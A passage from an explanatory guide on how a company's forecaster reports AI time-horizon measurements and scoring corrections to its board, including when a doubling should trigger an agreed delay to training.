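| The new model reaches 20 hours instead of the expected 16 | 12 months |

The new model was better than expected, but the correction hid this. A director who saw only the first and last rows would think that everything had gone to plan.

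The correction could also have switched off the company's alarm. The forecaster's scenarios used a time horizon of over 24 hours as the sign of a faster trend, and the new model reached only 20. But 20 hours is more than twice the corrected 9.6, so by the old scoring the model would have reached 25. This is why the finished page asks whether the figure has "more than doubled" and doesn't give a number of hours. The next page could report the change like this:

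> "Our new model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. Under the same scoring, the figure for last quarter's model was 9.6 hours. The figure has more than doubled, so we ask you to delay the next training run, as agreed. We have corrected our scoring, which lowered last quarter's figure from 12 hours to 9.6 but does not mean that our models are less capable."

A correction that affects only recent models also makes the trend less steep. If the company's models from a year ago kept their old scores, the 20% cut would lengthen the estimated doubling time from 4 months to about 4.5. Last quarter's lead time would then rise from 15 months to 18 rather than 16, and the forecaster should report that change under "method" as well.

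Headlines often mix these causes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reported that METR's estimated doubling time had fallen from seven months to about three and a half. For models released since 2023, METR's new tasks shortened the doubling time by only about a fifth. Most of the rest of the drop came from comparing a trend that began in 2019 with one for recent models only. A reader could mistakenly conclude from the two figures that AI progress had suddenly become twice as fast.

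An estimate can also change when the estimator sees more of the evidence. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR's corresponding figure was 1.9. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's directors could have had this information before the public did.

The forecaster should also check her revisions for a pattern. The Bank's staff found that past revisions to growth and unemployment forecasts predicted later ones. If every new page shortens the company's lead time by more than the months that have passed, she is probably adjusting too little each time. She should make a larger change and explain it.

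Cotra revised her forecast in public ten months before it was due. She stated her old range and explained how she had arrived at the median. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she had raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Readers could therefore trace the apparent error to her allowance for faster progress, which looked too small. A company can do the same if it keeps every old page exactly as the board saw it.

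Sometimes the tests change too much for new results to be compared directly with old ones. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company that adopts such tasks should run its previous model on them too. If it can't, it should start a new line on the fan chart, mark the break, and tell the board that it doesn't know how much of the change in results reflects a change in capability.
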